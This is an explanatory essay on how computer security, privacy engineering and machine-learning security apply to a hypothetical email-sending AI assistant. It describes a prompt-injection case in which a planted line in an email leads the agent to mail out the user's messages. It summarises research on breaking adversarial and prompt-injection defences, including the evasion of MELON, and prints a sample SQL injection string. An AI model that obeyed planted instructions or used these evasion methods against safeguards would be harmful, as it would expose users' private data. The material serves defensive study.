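# Where computer security, privacy engineering and machine-learning security meet

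## What each of the three fields protects, and how

Computer security, the oldest of the three fields, controls who can read, change or use a computer and the information in it. Privacy engineering limits the harm that people suffer when a system handles data about them. Machine-learning security deals with attacks on programs that learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules a programmer wrote.

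A product built on machine learning falls under all three fields, and practitioners have not settled on a way to combine them. Fortune (2026) described the guidance on securing AI systems as fragmented, with overlapping frameworks and little agreement on where to start. Part of the difficulty is that "protect" means something different in each field.

### An assistant that reads and sends mail

For example, a company might give its staff an email assistant. An employee types "find the landlord's last invoice and tell him we will pay on Friday", and the assistant searches the mailbox, reads what it finds and sends a reply. The assistant is built around a language model, a trained program that predicts the next token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one) from the text so far.

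Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. The model uses this sequence of numbers to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. Each result depends on the sequence and on the weights, which are numbers learned in training.

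The developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the landlord's email all enter the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat the parts differently, but the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency. Because no separate channel keeps instructions apart from quotations, the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

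On its own, a language model only produces text. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that ordinary software connects to tools for reading data and taking actions. The developer writes a description of each tool (search the mailbox, open a message, send a message) into the sequence. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the details, such as a recipient, a subject and a body, a surrounding program, here called the tool runner, recognises the pattern, stops the text generation and sends the actual request to the mail server with the employee's credentials. Everything the model does to the outside world goes through the tool runner. The tool runner then adds the server's reply to the sequence as more tokens, and the model continues. The landlord's invoice takes three such calls, and the second adds the landlord's own words to the sequence.

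Suppose also that the vendor trains its model further on stored mail from customers who ticked a consent box, a detail that matters for much of what follows.

### Computer security

Security engineers protect confidentiality (only people with permission can read the information), integrity (only people with permission can change it) and availability (the system works when its users need it). They begin with a threat model, a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. A reasonable threat model for the assistant covers the mailbox and the employee's right to send email in her own name. The attacker is a stranger who can email her as often as he likes but cannot log in to any machine at the company or the vendor. Small changes to the threat model can greatly change which defences are needed. If the attacker may also be a dishonest engineer at the vendor,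 for instance, keeping outsiders out is no longer enough.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an ordinary mail program, that includes the operating system, the mail server and the login service. Engineers try to keep it small because people can only inspect so much. The reference monitor is the component that checks every security-relevant request against a policy before the system carries it out. In the assistant, it fits most naturally in the tool runner or the mail server.

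If only the language model's own output stops the assistant from forwarding the whole mailbox to a stranger, the model is part of the trusted computing base. That base then includes a large number of weights that nobody can review line by line.

Much of this vocabulary took shape in the time-sharing era, when many users first shared one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, so it offered designers eight rules of thumb to make flaws rarer and less serious. The right-hand column applies these rules to the assistant.

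| Principle | Rule | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | The rules for sending mail sit in a short program that one person can read in full |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule permits | The tool runner sends to approved addresses and refuses all others |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | The check runs on each tool call, including the fortieth in a session |
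| Open design | Do not rely on the attacker's ignorance | The defence holds even if the stranger has read the developer's instructions |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A message about a payment needs the employee's click as well as the model's call |
| Least privilege | Give each component only the permissions its task needs | A request for a summary runs with no sending tool at all |
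| Least common mechanism | Share little machinery between users | Two employees' sessions have no common memory |
| Psychological acceptability | Make safe use the easy use | Confirmation questions come rarely enough that people still read them |

Saltzer and Schroeder presented these principles as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves careful review but may still be fine. They added two principles from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. Work factor means comparing the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Compromise recording means settling for reliable evidence of a break-in where prevention is too expensive.

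Their glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. This term fits the assistant better than anything in the list, because the assistant is a borrowed program with access to private data. But releasing information is much of its job, so full confinement would make it useless, and the engineer has to decide which releases to allow.

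The same glossary defines privacy as the ability of an individual or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released. Privacy engineers have since found this focus on controlling release too narrow.

### Privacy engineering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards, gave a working definition of privacy engineering in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017). Under this definition, privacy engineering aims at freedom from conditions that can cause people problems, with unacceptable consequences, when a system processes data that someone can link to them. In this account, security risk comes from unauthorised activity, while privacy risk can also be a by-product of processing that the organisation planned and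 permitted, with no attacker involved.

Their leading example is the smart electricity meter, whose detailed readings can show when a house is occupied and which appliances are running. Some communities resisted the meters largely because of what the readings reveal about life at home, and less because they doubted that the utility could keep the data safe. Better database security would not address that objection. Security measures can also add to the problem. Brooks and colleagues note that constant monitoring of network activity reveals things about people that have no bearing on security. In the assistant's case, an employer with proper administrator rights could ask it which staff have been writing to recruiters, and every access involved would be authorized.

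To give engineers something to build towards, NIST set three objectives beside the security trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the wording that Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management* reproduces, they come to this:

- **Predictability** means that individuals, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about personal data and what the system does with it.
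- **Manageability** means that the operator can administer the data in fine detail, including changing it, deleting it and disclosing parts of it.
- **Disassociability** means that the system processes data or events without tying them to individuals or devices any more than its operation requires.

Predictability is harder to achieve than giving the usual privacy notice. Brooks and colleagues suggest checking whether people read and understood the notice, whereas an audit would normally check only that one exists. The assistant fails this test if employees would be surprised to learn that last year's mail helped train this year's model, and most probably would be, whether or not they had ticked a box.

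Manageability is a property of a system and does not by itself give anyone a right. NIST points out that a fraud-detection system should not let the people it monitors edit their own records, but someone must be able to correct them. The vendor can manage mail in a database fairly easily, but once a model has been trained on that mail, finding and removing one person's contribution to the weights is much harder.

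Disassociability differs from confidentiality in that it limits what insiders see rather than keeping outsiders out. A vendor engineer repairing the tool runner needs to know that a message failed to go out, but not who wrote to whom. Brooks and colleagues add that a link between data and a person does not become an operational requirement just because it is difficult to remove. In the drafts that NIST (2014) showed at a workshop, the third objective was still confidentiality. Those slides left attacks by malicious outsiders to "standard security principles" and reserved the new objectives for the unanticipated consequences of normal system behaviour. That division is sensible as long as someone is also dealing with the attacks.

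Privacy engineers have threat models of their own. The best-known method is LINDDUN, which researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed, and whose name comes from seven kinds of threat that Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists:

- linking: connecting two items about a person, even without knowing who it is;
- identifying: working out who the person is;
- non-repudiation: leaving a person unable to deny having said or done something;
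- detecting: learning that a record exists without reading it;
- data disclosure: learning what a record contains;
- unawareness: keeping people ignorant of what happens to their data;
- non-compliance: departing from the law or from stated policy.

An analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system, checks each element for each threat, decides which threats to treat, and repeats the process when the system changes. NIST did this for a workflow that handles human genetic samples. At the step where a laboratory passes a sample to a technician, the only threat NIST found was linking. If colleagues know that the technician works on one disease, sending the technician a sample connects it to that disease. Similarly, a message to an oncology clinic reveals something before anyone opens it. According to Open University, most companies consider only data disclosure and non-compliance,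 so they would miss this kind of threat.

*Privacy threat modeling* (Wuyts, 2023) compares LINDDUN, a list of privacy threats, with STRIDE, a common checklist for security threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege). Both lists include disclosure, but they contradict each other on deniability. STRIDE counts it as a threat if a user can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise, while LINDDUN counts it as a threat if the user cannot deny it. A permanent log of every message the assistant opened and sent is therefore a safeguard under STRIDE and a hazard under LINDDUN, and neither list determines how long the company should keep it.

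### Machine-learning security

Attacks on a machine-learning model happen either during training, when the attacker influences what the model learns, or during use, when the attacker targets the finished model. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023), a guide for the UK-backed Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, covers the main kinds.

- *Data poisoning* plants training data that changes what the trained model does.
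- A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning after which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.
- *Evasion* alters an input on purpose so that a finished model gets it wrong; the altered input is an adversarial example.
- *Membership inference* works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.
- *Model extraction* uses a model's answers to build a copy of it.

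In an evasion attack on a classifier C (a model that sorts inputs into categories), the attacker starts with an input x and looks for the smallest change δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ is still a valid input. If he has the model's weights, he can keep them fixed, compute how the model's error changes with the input, and adjust the input to raise the error. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights and lower the error. Without the weights, he can send the model queries and learn from its answers.

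The requirement to change an input as little as possible comes from research on images, where the altered picture should look the same to a person. It suits email poorly, because a phishing message that gets past the assistant's filter need not resemble any earlier message, but must still work as phishing. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call attacks that respect such limits "realisable", and give the example of malware that must still run after its author has disguised it.

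Researchers tried early on to organize all this using ideas from computer security. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) sorted attacks under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and noted that work on the subject was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with few attempts at a common vocabulary. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, went further and discussed Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles one at a time, counting ten because he included the two they had set apart.

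The principle of open design carries over well. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can query the model, train a substitute on its answers and practise attacks on the substitute. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. The idea of a trusted computing base also carries over. A model can be no more secure than the machine that hosts it, and when a network relies on a model to detect intruders, an attack on the model can bring down the network.

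Papernot has difficulty applying the reference monitor to machine learning, where the requests are user queries and the monitor guards the model or its predictions. Many services barely check who is asking. Worse, the monitor would have to reject inputs that the model was never meant to handle, and nobody can specify which inputs those are. Refusing to answer when the model's confidence is low is not a reliable fail-safe default, because an attacker can often make the model confident in a wrong answer. The underlying problem is a missing specification. Privacy has a formal one in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. There was no formal specification for "the model does its task and only its task", and a monitor needs a precise policy to enforce.

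That talk, given before agents were common, was about models that sort and predict. A tool call is easier to check than a prediction, because "send this text to that address" has a definite recipient that a program can compare with a list. So his pessimism applies fully to what goes into the assistant's model, but less to what the tool runner does afterwards.

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, written for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) thought that Papernot had shown how to protect an existing system but had only begun to address how to design one. Using a method from software security, they split a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world to outputs, and looked for what could go wrong in each. They identified 78 risks. Adversarial examples and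 data poisoning are the first two in their top ten, which also includes overfitting (a model memorising its training data) and results that nobody can reproduce, neither of which needs an attacker.

McGraw and colleagues' strongest claim is that data matter more than anything else in securing a machine-learning system. If a model learns from public sources, an attacker who tampers with those sources before training doesn't need to break into the finished product. McGraw and colleagues also found limits in the borrowed principles. Papernot had suggested applying least privilege by removing a system's access to its training data once training ends. They recommend the same, but add that the model by then represents the confidential data, so an attack through ordinary queries may still reach them. Showing a confidence score beside each answer is good engineering, but it can also help an attacker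 refine the next attempt. They also warn briefly, far down their list, that mixing data with commands leads to trouble, which applies to the email assistant's single sequence.

The number 78 reflects how thoroughly the group looked and doesn't measure how often any of these things happen. The ranking is also a matter of judgement. A later analysis of language models identified 81 risks. McGraw attributes 23 of them to black-box models, whose users cannot see inside them, and argues that these risks call for regulation.

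### What each specialist would miss in the assistant

A security engineer who reviews the assistant checks the logins, the encryption, the permissions on the mail server and the code of the tool runner. Even if all of these are sound, a stranger can send the employee a message containing a line that asks for her ten latest emails. When she next asks for a summary of her inbox, the model can follow that line and call the sending tool. The reference monitor allows the call because the session is valid, she may use the tool, and the policy lets her assistant send her mail.

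The privacy engineer follows the personal data, and would notice people the others tend to forget, those who write to the employee and never agreed to anything. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), summarising a white paper on privacy and machine learning, notes that a model's inferences can harm people who were not in its training data, and that practices built around access control do not address this. For example, an assistant might conclude from a correspondent's phrasing that he is ill. But if someone tampers with the assistant so that outgoing invoices carry a different bank account number, a privacy review is unlikely to catch it, because no personal data goes anywhere unexpected. Such a review also has little reason to cover trade secrets in the mailbox, which Brooks and colleagues class as purely a security matter.

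The machine-learning specialist attacks the model with crafted messages, checks the vendor's training mail for poisoned examples and tries to extract memorised text from the weights. Even if the model passes all these tests, the tool runner may take the mailbox number from the web request without checking that it belongs to the logged-in user. Anyone on the staff could then change one digit and read a colleague's mail, with an accurate summary from a model that is working correctly.

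## Software bugs and learned failures: finding, measuring and fixing them

If an employee can read a colleague's mail by changing one digit in a web request, the mail system has an ordinary software bug. Security engineers' usual routine for such bugs assumes that someone made a mistake in a particular place and that correcting it fixes the problem. Neither assumption holds when the failure lies in a trained model.

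### From a bug report to a patch

Suppose the vendor also sells a version of the email assistant that companies install on their own servers, and an outside researcher finds the mailbox bug in it. She privately sends the vendor instructions for reproducing the bug, and they agree on a date when she will publish, by which time the vendor should have a fix ready. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, keeps the bug from attackers while customers cannot protect themselves, and the agreed date gives the vendor a reason to act on the report promptly.

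The bug also needs an identifier that everyone can use. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of flaws in particular products. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities, many of them software vendors, give each flaw an identifier such as CVE-2024-3303. Its record lists the product and the affected versions and describes what an attacker can do. Most records also point to an entry in the CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration), which sorts flaws by the kind of mistake behind them, whatever the product. The mailbox bug falls under CWE-639, authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key, where the key is the mailbox number.

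The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies whose models find bugs in other people's software, and these rules illustrate what a CVE record requires. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, name the CWE class, list the affected versions and, where feasible, propose a fix. They must also tell the supplier before going public. If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the company may assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so.

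One new line of code fixes the mailbox bug. Before the tool runner fetches a mailbox, the line compares the mailbox's owner with the logged-in user and refuses the request if they differ. The check works the same way for every mailbox number, including those nobody has tried. The vendor can add a test that makes the forbidden request and checks that it is refused, then run it against every later version. Customers can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. Patches sometimes miss a second route to the same data, but a reviewer can search the code for other places that fetch mail and check each one.

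### A failure with no faulty line

The assistant also has a phishing filter, a small model that the vendor trained on messages people had labelled. Suppose a phishing message gets through because its writer changed the phrasing. An engineer who reads the code will find that it correctly multiplies numbers from the message by the model's weights and adds up the results. The wrong answer comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights produce the right answers on other messages.

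Researchers have studied these failures most thoroughly on images, where it is easy to measure how much an attacker has changed. Treat a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let y be its correct label, θ the model's weights, and ℓ the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. To make an adversarial example, an attacker can set a limit ε on the change δ and raise the loss as far as it will go within that limit:

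maximise ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε keeps the altered picture looking like the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly uses ε = 0.031, about eight of the usual 256 brightness levels. Its attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. They move every value a small step in that direction, pull back any value past the limit, and repeat this between 100 and 10,000 times.

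A defender can use the same procedure in adversarial training, solving the attacker's problem for each training picture and then training the model to label the altered picture correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, a model trained this way got 47% right under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues at ε = 0.031, where an ordinary model gets almost none. The training helps mainly against the kind of change it used, so it protects much less against an attacker who alters a few pixels a lot rather than all of them a little.

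Retraining the phishing filter has the same drawback. If the vendor adds a missed message to the training data, the filter will probably catch that message next time, but this is little evidence that it will catch the next rewording. Because the filter uses the same weights for all mail, retraining may also change how it classifies a harmless invoice. The vendor therefore has to repeat the whole evaluation after each fix.

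Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers then have full access to the model, and that the developer cannot mitigate a flaw after release. Installed software has a milder version of this problem, because some customers never update. Most customers do want the update, since the flaw endangers them, and the same is true of people using an open-weight model that falls for phishing. But if the flaw lets a user persuade the model to help with a crime, the person holding the old copy may want to keep it.

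### Why average accuracy says little about an attacker

Developers usually report a mail filter's accuracy, the share of a test set that it gets right. The test set is a sample of mail that people happened to send, so accuracy estimates how well the filter will do on similar mail. An attacker searches for messages that the filter gets wrong, however rare they are in ordinary mail. For example, Athalye and colleagues attacked an image classifier that was right on 95% of ordinary pictures and was protected by PixelDefend, a defence that nudges each picture towards what normal pictures look like. The PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%.

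A filter that stops most real attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose the phishing filter stops 99% of attempts, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) is 1%. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Over 500 attempts, that chance is about 99%. The attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. If the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, that number rises to 693, which a program can still send easily.

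This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same 1% chance whatever happened to the others. There are several ways for this to be wrong:

- If the attacker sends one identical message 500 times, a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input will stop all of them or none, and the extra attempts gain him nothing.
- If he rewords the message each time and can tell which versions came closer, his fiftieth attempt is better than his first, and the calculation understates the risk.
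- The 1% may be an average over attackers of very different skill. If one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the skilled one needs a single message.

The 63% is therefore a baseline, and for a patient attacker who gets feedback it is probably too low.

The way a tester combines the results of several attacks also affects how robust a model appears. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the test pictures and another fools it on the other half. The model has 50% accuracy against each attack alone, but an attacker who can use either one fools it on every picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture and then averaging.

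### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied the defences in papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine whose designers claimed security against an attacker who can see the whole model, leaving out two with mathematical proofs and one with a weaker claim. They then attacked each defence under the threat model its designers had stated, with the same limit on how much an image could be changed.

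Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so attacks that follow the gradient got stuck. The designers concluded from the failed attacks that their models were robust, but in most cases altered pictures that fool the models still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

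Their methods were fairly simple. Several defences clean up a picture before the model classifies it, using a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Since the cleaned picture is close to the original, the attacker can run the step normally but calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many rounds. Against defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one such defence, which resizes and pads each picture at random, had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

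Thermometer encoding is a defence that changes how a model represents pixel values. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy under attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reached by itself. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that one.

Athalye and colleagues concluded from this that an evaluation needs an adaptive attack, one that the tester constructs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it. This has since become standard advice. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper also lists warning signs that a test is faulty. For instance, an attacker who may change a picture without any limit should always succeed, because he can replace it with a different picture. If an attack fails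 even then, the attack itself must be faulty.

Two of the nine defences met their claims, and both were forms of adversarial training. Their designers had claimed less than most of the others, and one claimed only 16% accuracy under a smaller change. In 2018 it was already possible to modestly increase the number of pictures a model gets right under attack.

### Twelve defences in 2025

Language models brought new defences and, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a return to weaker testing. Researchers often tested their defences against fixed lists of old attack texts, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. The paper's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. Some of these target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules, and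 the others target prompt injection.

The attacks came from four families. The first adapts the gradient method, which works poorly on text because words cannot change by tiny amounts. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, rewarding it for success. The third is a search that keeps a pool of attack texts, has a language model suggest variations, and retains the ones that score best. The fourth consists of attacks written by more than 500 people in a contest. The team picked the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence and checked successes by hand, in case the scoring software had wrongly counted a failed attack as a success.

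| How the defence works | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success, against as little as 1% for a fixed list of attacks |
| | RPO | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against a reported 2% |
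| Puts a separate detector beside the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |
| | Data Sentinel | Attacker switched the model to a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy |

MELON shows why an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the data. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the data, and MELON flags it. The search attack often succeeded by luck, with texts that worked only in the first run. Once the team gave the search full details of MELON, it soon found texts that told the model not to make the attacker's tool call when summarising.

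Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers across defences, because they tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used or on a similar one. The tests also favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. A stranger emailing the assistant would not see that score. These conditions are right for finding out whether a defence can fail, but less useful for estimating how often it would fail against an ordinary scammer. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

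The human contest partly answers the objection about access, since participants succeeded in every case even with limited information and feedback. The team compared the search attack with the human contestants on a subset of scenarios, where the search attack succeeded in 69% and the humans in 100%. The 100% is for the contestants collectively, so it means that someone in a large crowd will find a way in, much as the calculation for 500 emails would suggest.

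Some defenders now design for this situation. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. They still want more robust models, which reduce the load on other defences, but argue that security must not depend on them. Past broken defences cannot prove the conjecture, but they do shift the burden of proof. After the failures of 2018 and 2025, a claim of near-zero attack success on a fixed list of attacks deserves very little weight.

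### Is "unpatchable" the right word?

Sinha and colleagues call many AI vulnerabilities unpatchable. Their main case is adversarial examples, which researchers had studied for more than a decade with little progress. They also argue that computer security already has to deal with flaws of this kind.

Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. When a guess is wrong, it throws the results away, but traces stay in its fast memory, and another program can sometimes recover secrets from them by timing its own reads. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The protocol has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can claim addresses that belong to someone else and draw in their traffic.

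In both cases, according to Sinha and colleagues, the industry blocks specific attacks where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. This seems a good model for AI products, and it is evidence that security engineers do have experience with problems they can't fix.

The parallel is weaker as an account of why the flaws persist. Spectre and the BGP flaw both have known remedies that are impractical to adopt. Engineers understand what causes Spectre and could build a processor that never guesses ahead, but it would be much slower. They also know how to make networks sign their BGP announcements, but tens of thousands of networks would have to change together. Adversarial examples have no known remedy, at least for a model that has to handle open-ended inputs. Adversarial training comes closest, and it leaves a large share of the failures in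 place.

Sinha and colleagues think AI has one advantage over the internet, because its users are not yet locked into insecure designs as the internet is with BGP. They hope developers will standardise on safer designs while this is still easy.

"Unpatchable" also describes models better than it describes products. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion thread that only some users may read). According to the record for CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, the flaw affects versions before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 in their respective series. As with the mailbox bug, a customer can check the version number. A vendor can often fix a flaw like this by limiting which data the model sees or where its output can go, even if the model remains as easy to fool.

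### Recording the class and the instance separately

Sinha and colleagues propose that security teams treat an unpatchable AI vulnerability as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific case as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. The class would stay open indefinitely while vendors closed the cases one at a time. They also want longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties, especially for open-weight models, where publishing a flaw before anyone can respond does more damage.

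The CWE list, run by the American non-profit MITRE, has had a class for adversarial inputs since March 2018 (CVE Find, *CWE-1039 Detail*) and one for prompt injection since November 2024 (CVE Find, *CWE-1427 Detail*). MITRE now groups these with other weaknesses related to AI products, including failure to check a generative model's output. Under MITRE's *CWE-1039*, analysts may file real vulnerabilities as adversarial-input flaws only in limited situations and after careful review, but MITRE's *CWE-1427* has no such restriction for prompt injection.

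Adversarial inputs have still produced individual CVE records. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a medium-severity flaw in Windows Hello, which lets people log in to Windows with their face or fingerprint. Someone with local access could use an altered input to pass as another user. Under the proposal, Microsoft can close this record while the class it belongs to stays open.

Counting the instances is harder. Numbering authorities generally count two flaws when a vendor could fix one without fixing the other, which works for code. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. Issuing 265 identifiers would be silly, but a single identifier would add little to the class except a product name. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor the CWE entries settle this. A workable rule might be to count the harmful actions an attacker achieves, such as reading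 a private issue, regardless of the wording used.

In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard from a working group that had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE identifier. The group thought that most issues arise in the applications around models and relatively few in the models themselves. The records so far fit that view. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57% concerned AI, most of them traditional flaws. But the classifier will have made some mistakes, and the CVE list attracts flaws that look like software bugs, so these results don't show how common learned failures are. The database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists only 29 vulnerabilities under prompt injection.

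### Where an AI flaw goes in 2026

Someone who finds a way to make a model misbehave has no single place to report it if the problem isn't a vulnerability in a specific product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They define a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm, and an incident as an event in which harm, loss or a violation has occurred. Some of the twelve systems accept only flaw reports or only incident reports, and it is often hard to tell which.

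One of OpenAI's reporting forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name. Many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed, and some published their jailbreaks on social media instead.

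A learned failure often affects several companies' models, so when information about it isn't shared, other companies' models can stay vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues mention a method for extracting training data from a model, which its discoverers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

One proposed remedy, described in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), is to create AI disclosure centres that would route each report by its tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency to all those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The proposal also includes standard report templates and legal protection for people who test in good faith. According to Sinha and colleagues, its supporters believe that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that applying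 cybersecurity's procedures to it would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast.

Sinha and colleagues oppose separate centres because attackers take whichever route is easiest, whether through the model or the code. The GitLab flaw would be awkward for two separate bodies to handle, since it needed both a model that follows planted text and a product that gave the model access to something worth stealing. But a model that can be manipulated into giving dangerous advice may have no software flaw, and the CVE process is of little use there.

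FLARE-AI tries to avoid the choice. A reporter fills in one form, whose questions depend on the type of flaw, and can then send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Longpre and colleagues developed the system with MITRE, the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon (a long-standing coordinator of software disclosures) and several AI companies. It looks like the most practical of the proposals because it doesn't need agreement on who should be in charge, though someone at each destination still has to read the reports.

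There are too few people to review vulnerability reports. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported more than 67,000 new CVE records by 18 September 2026, partly because AI models have become good at finding ordinary bugs in code. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to issue identifiers for bugs that their models discover in certain software. The authority doesn't cover failures in the models themselves. NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, said in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely score flaws that the numbering authority had already scored. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), NIST also moved most of its backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled".

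This strain gives supporters of separate centres a practical argument they didn't have in 2025, since reports about model behaviour could easily get lost among tens of thousands of software bugs. But new centres would have to recruit from the same small group of people who can judge such reports, many of whom already work for the organisations that are falling behind.

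## Instructions and data in the same text

Prompt injection is related to older vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which also arose because a program mixed its instructions with data that a stranger could supply. Engineers dealt with two of these vulnerabilities by making the machine itself keep instructions and data separate. How much of the email assistant's security can rest on its language model depends on whether anyone can do the same for the model.

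### How a database and a processor keep them apart

Programs usually query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the assistant's vendor also provides a plain search page, where an employee called Anna types a sender's name and sees the subject lines of that person's messages to her. A careless programmer builds the query by pasting whatever she typed between quotation marks:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'anna' AND sender = '[typed text]'`

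This works if she types a name. If she types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'anna' AND sender = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now means "either the message is Anna's and comes from x, or 1 equals 1". The second half is always true, so this attack, called SQL injection, gives Anna the subject line of every message in the company.

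A parameterised query prevents it. The program first sends the database a query with gaps in it:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?`

The database works out which operations this requires before it receives any input. The values arrive separately, and the database only compares them with what it has stored. It now treats Anna's odd text as a name, and no sender has that name, so the search returns nothing. A cleverer text would fail too, because the instructions are fixed before it arrives. This protects only values, though. A programmer who lets users choose a column name, for example, still has to put that name into the query itself and check it some other way.

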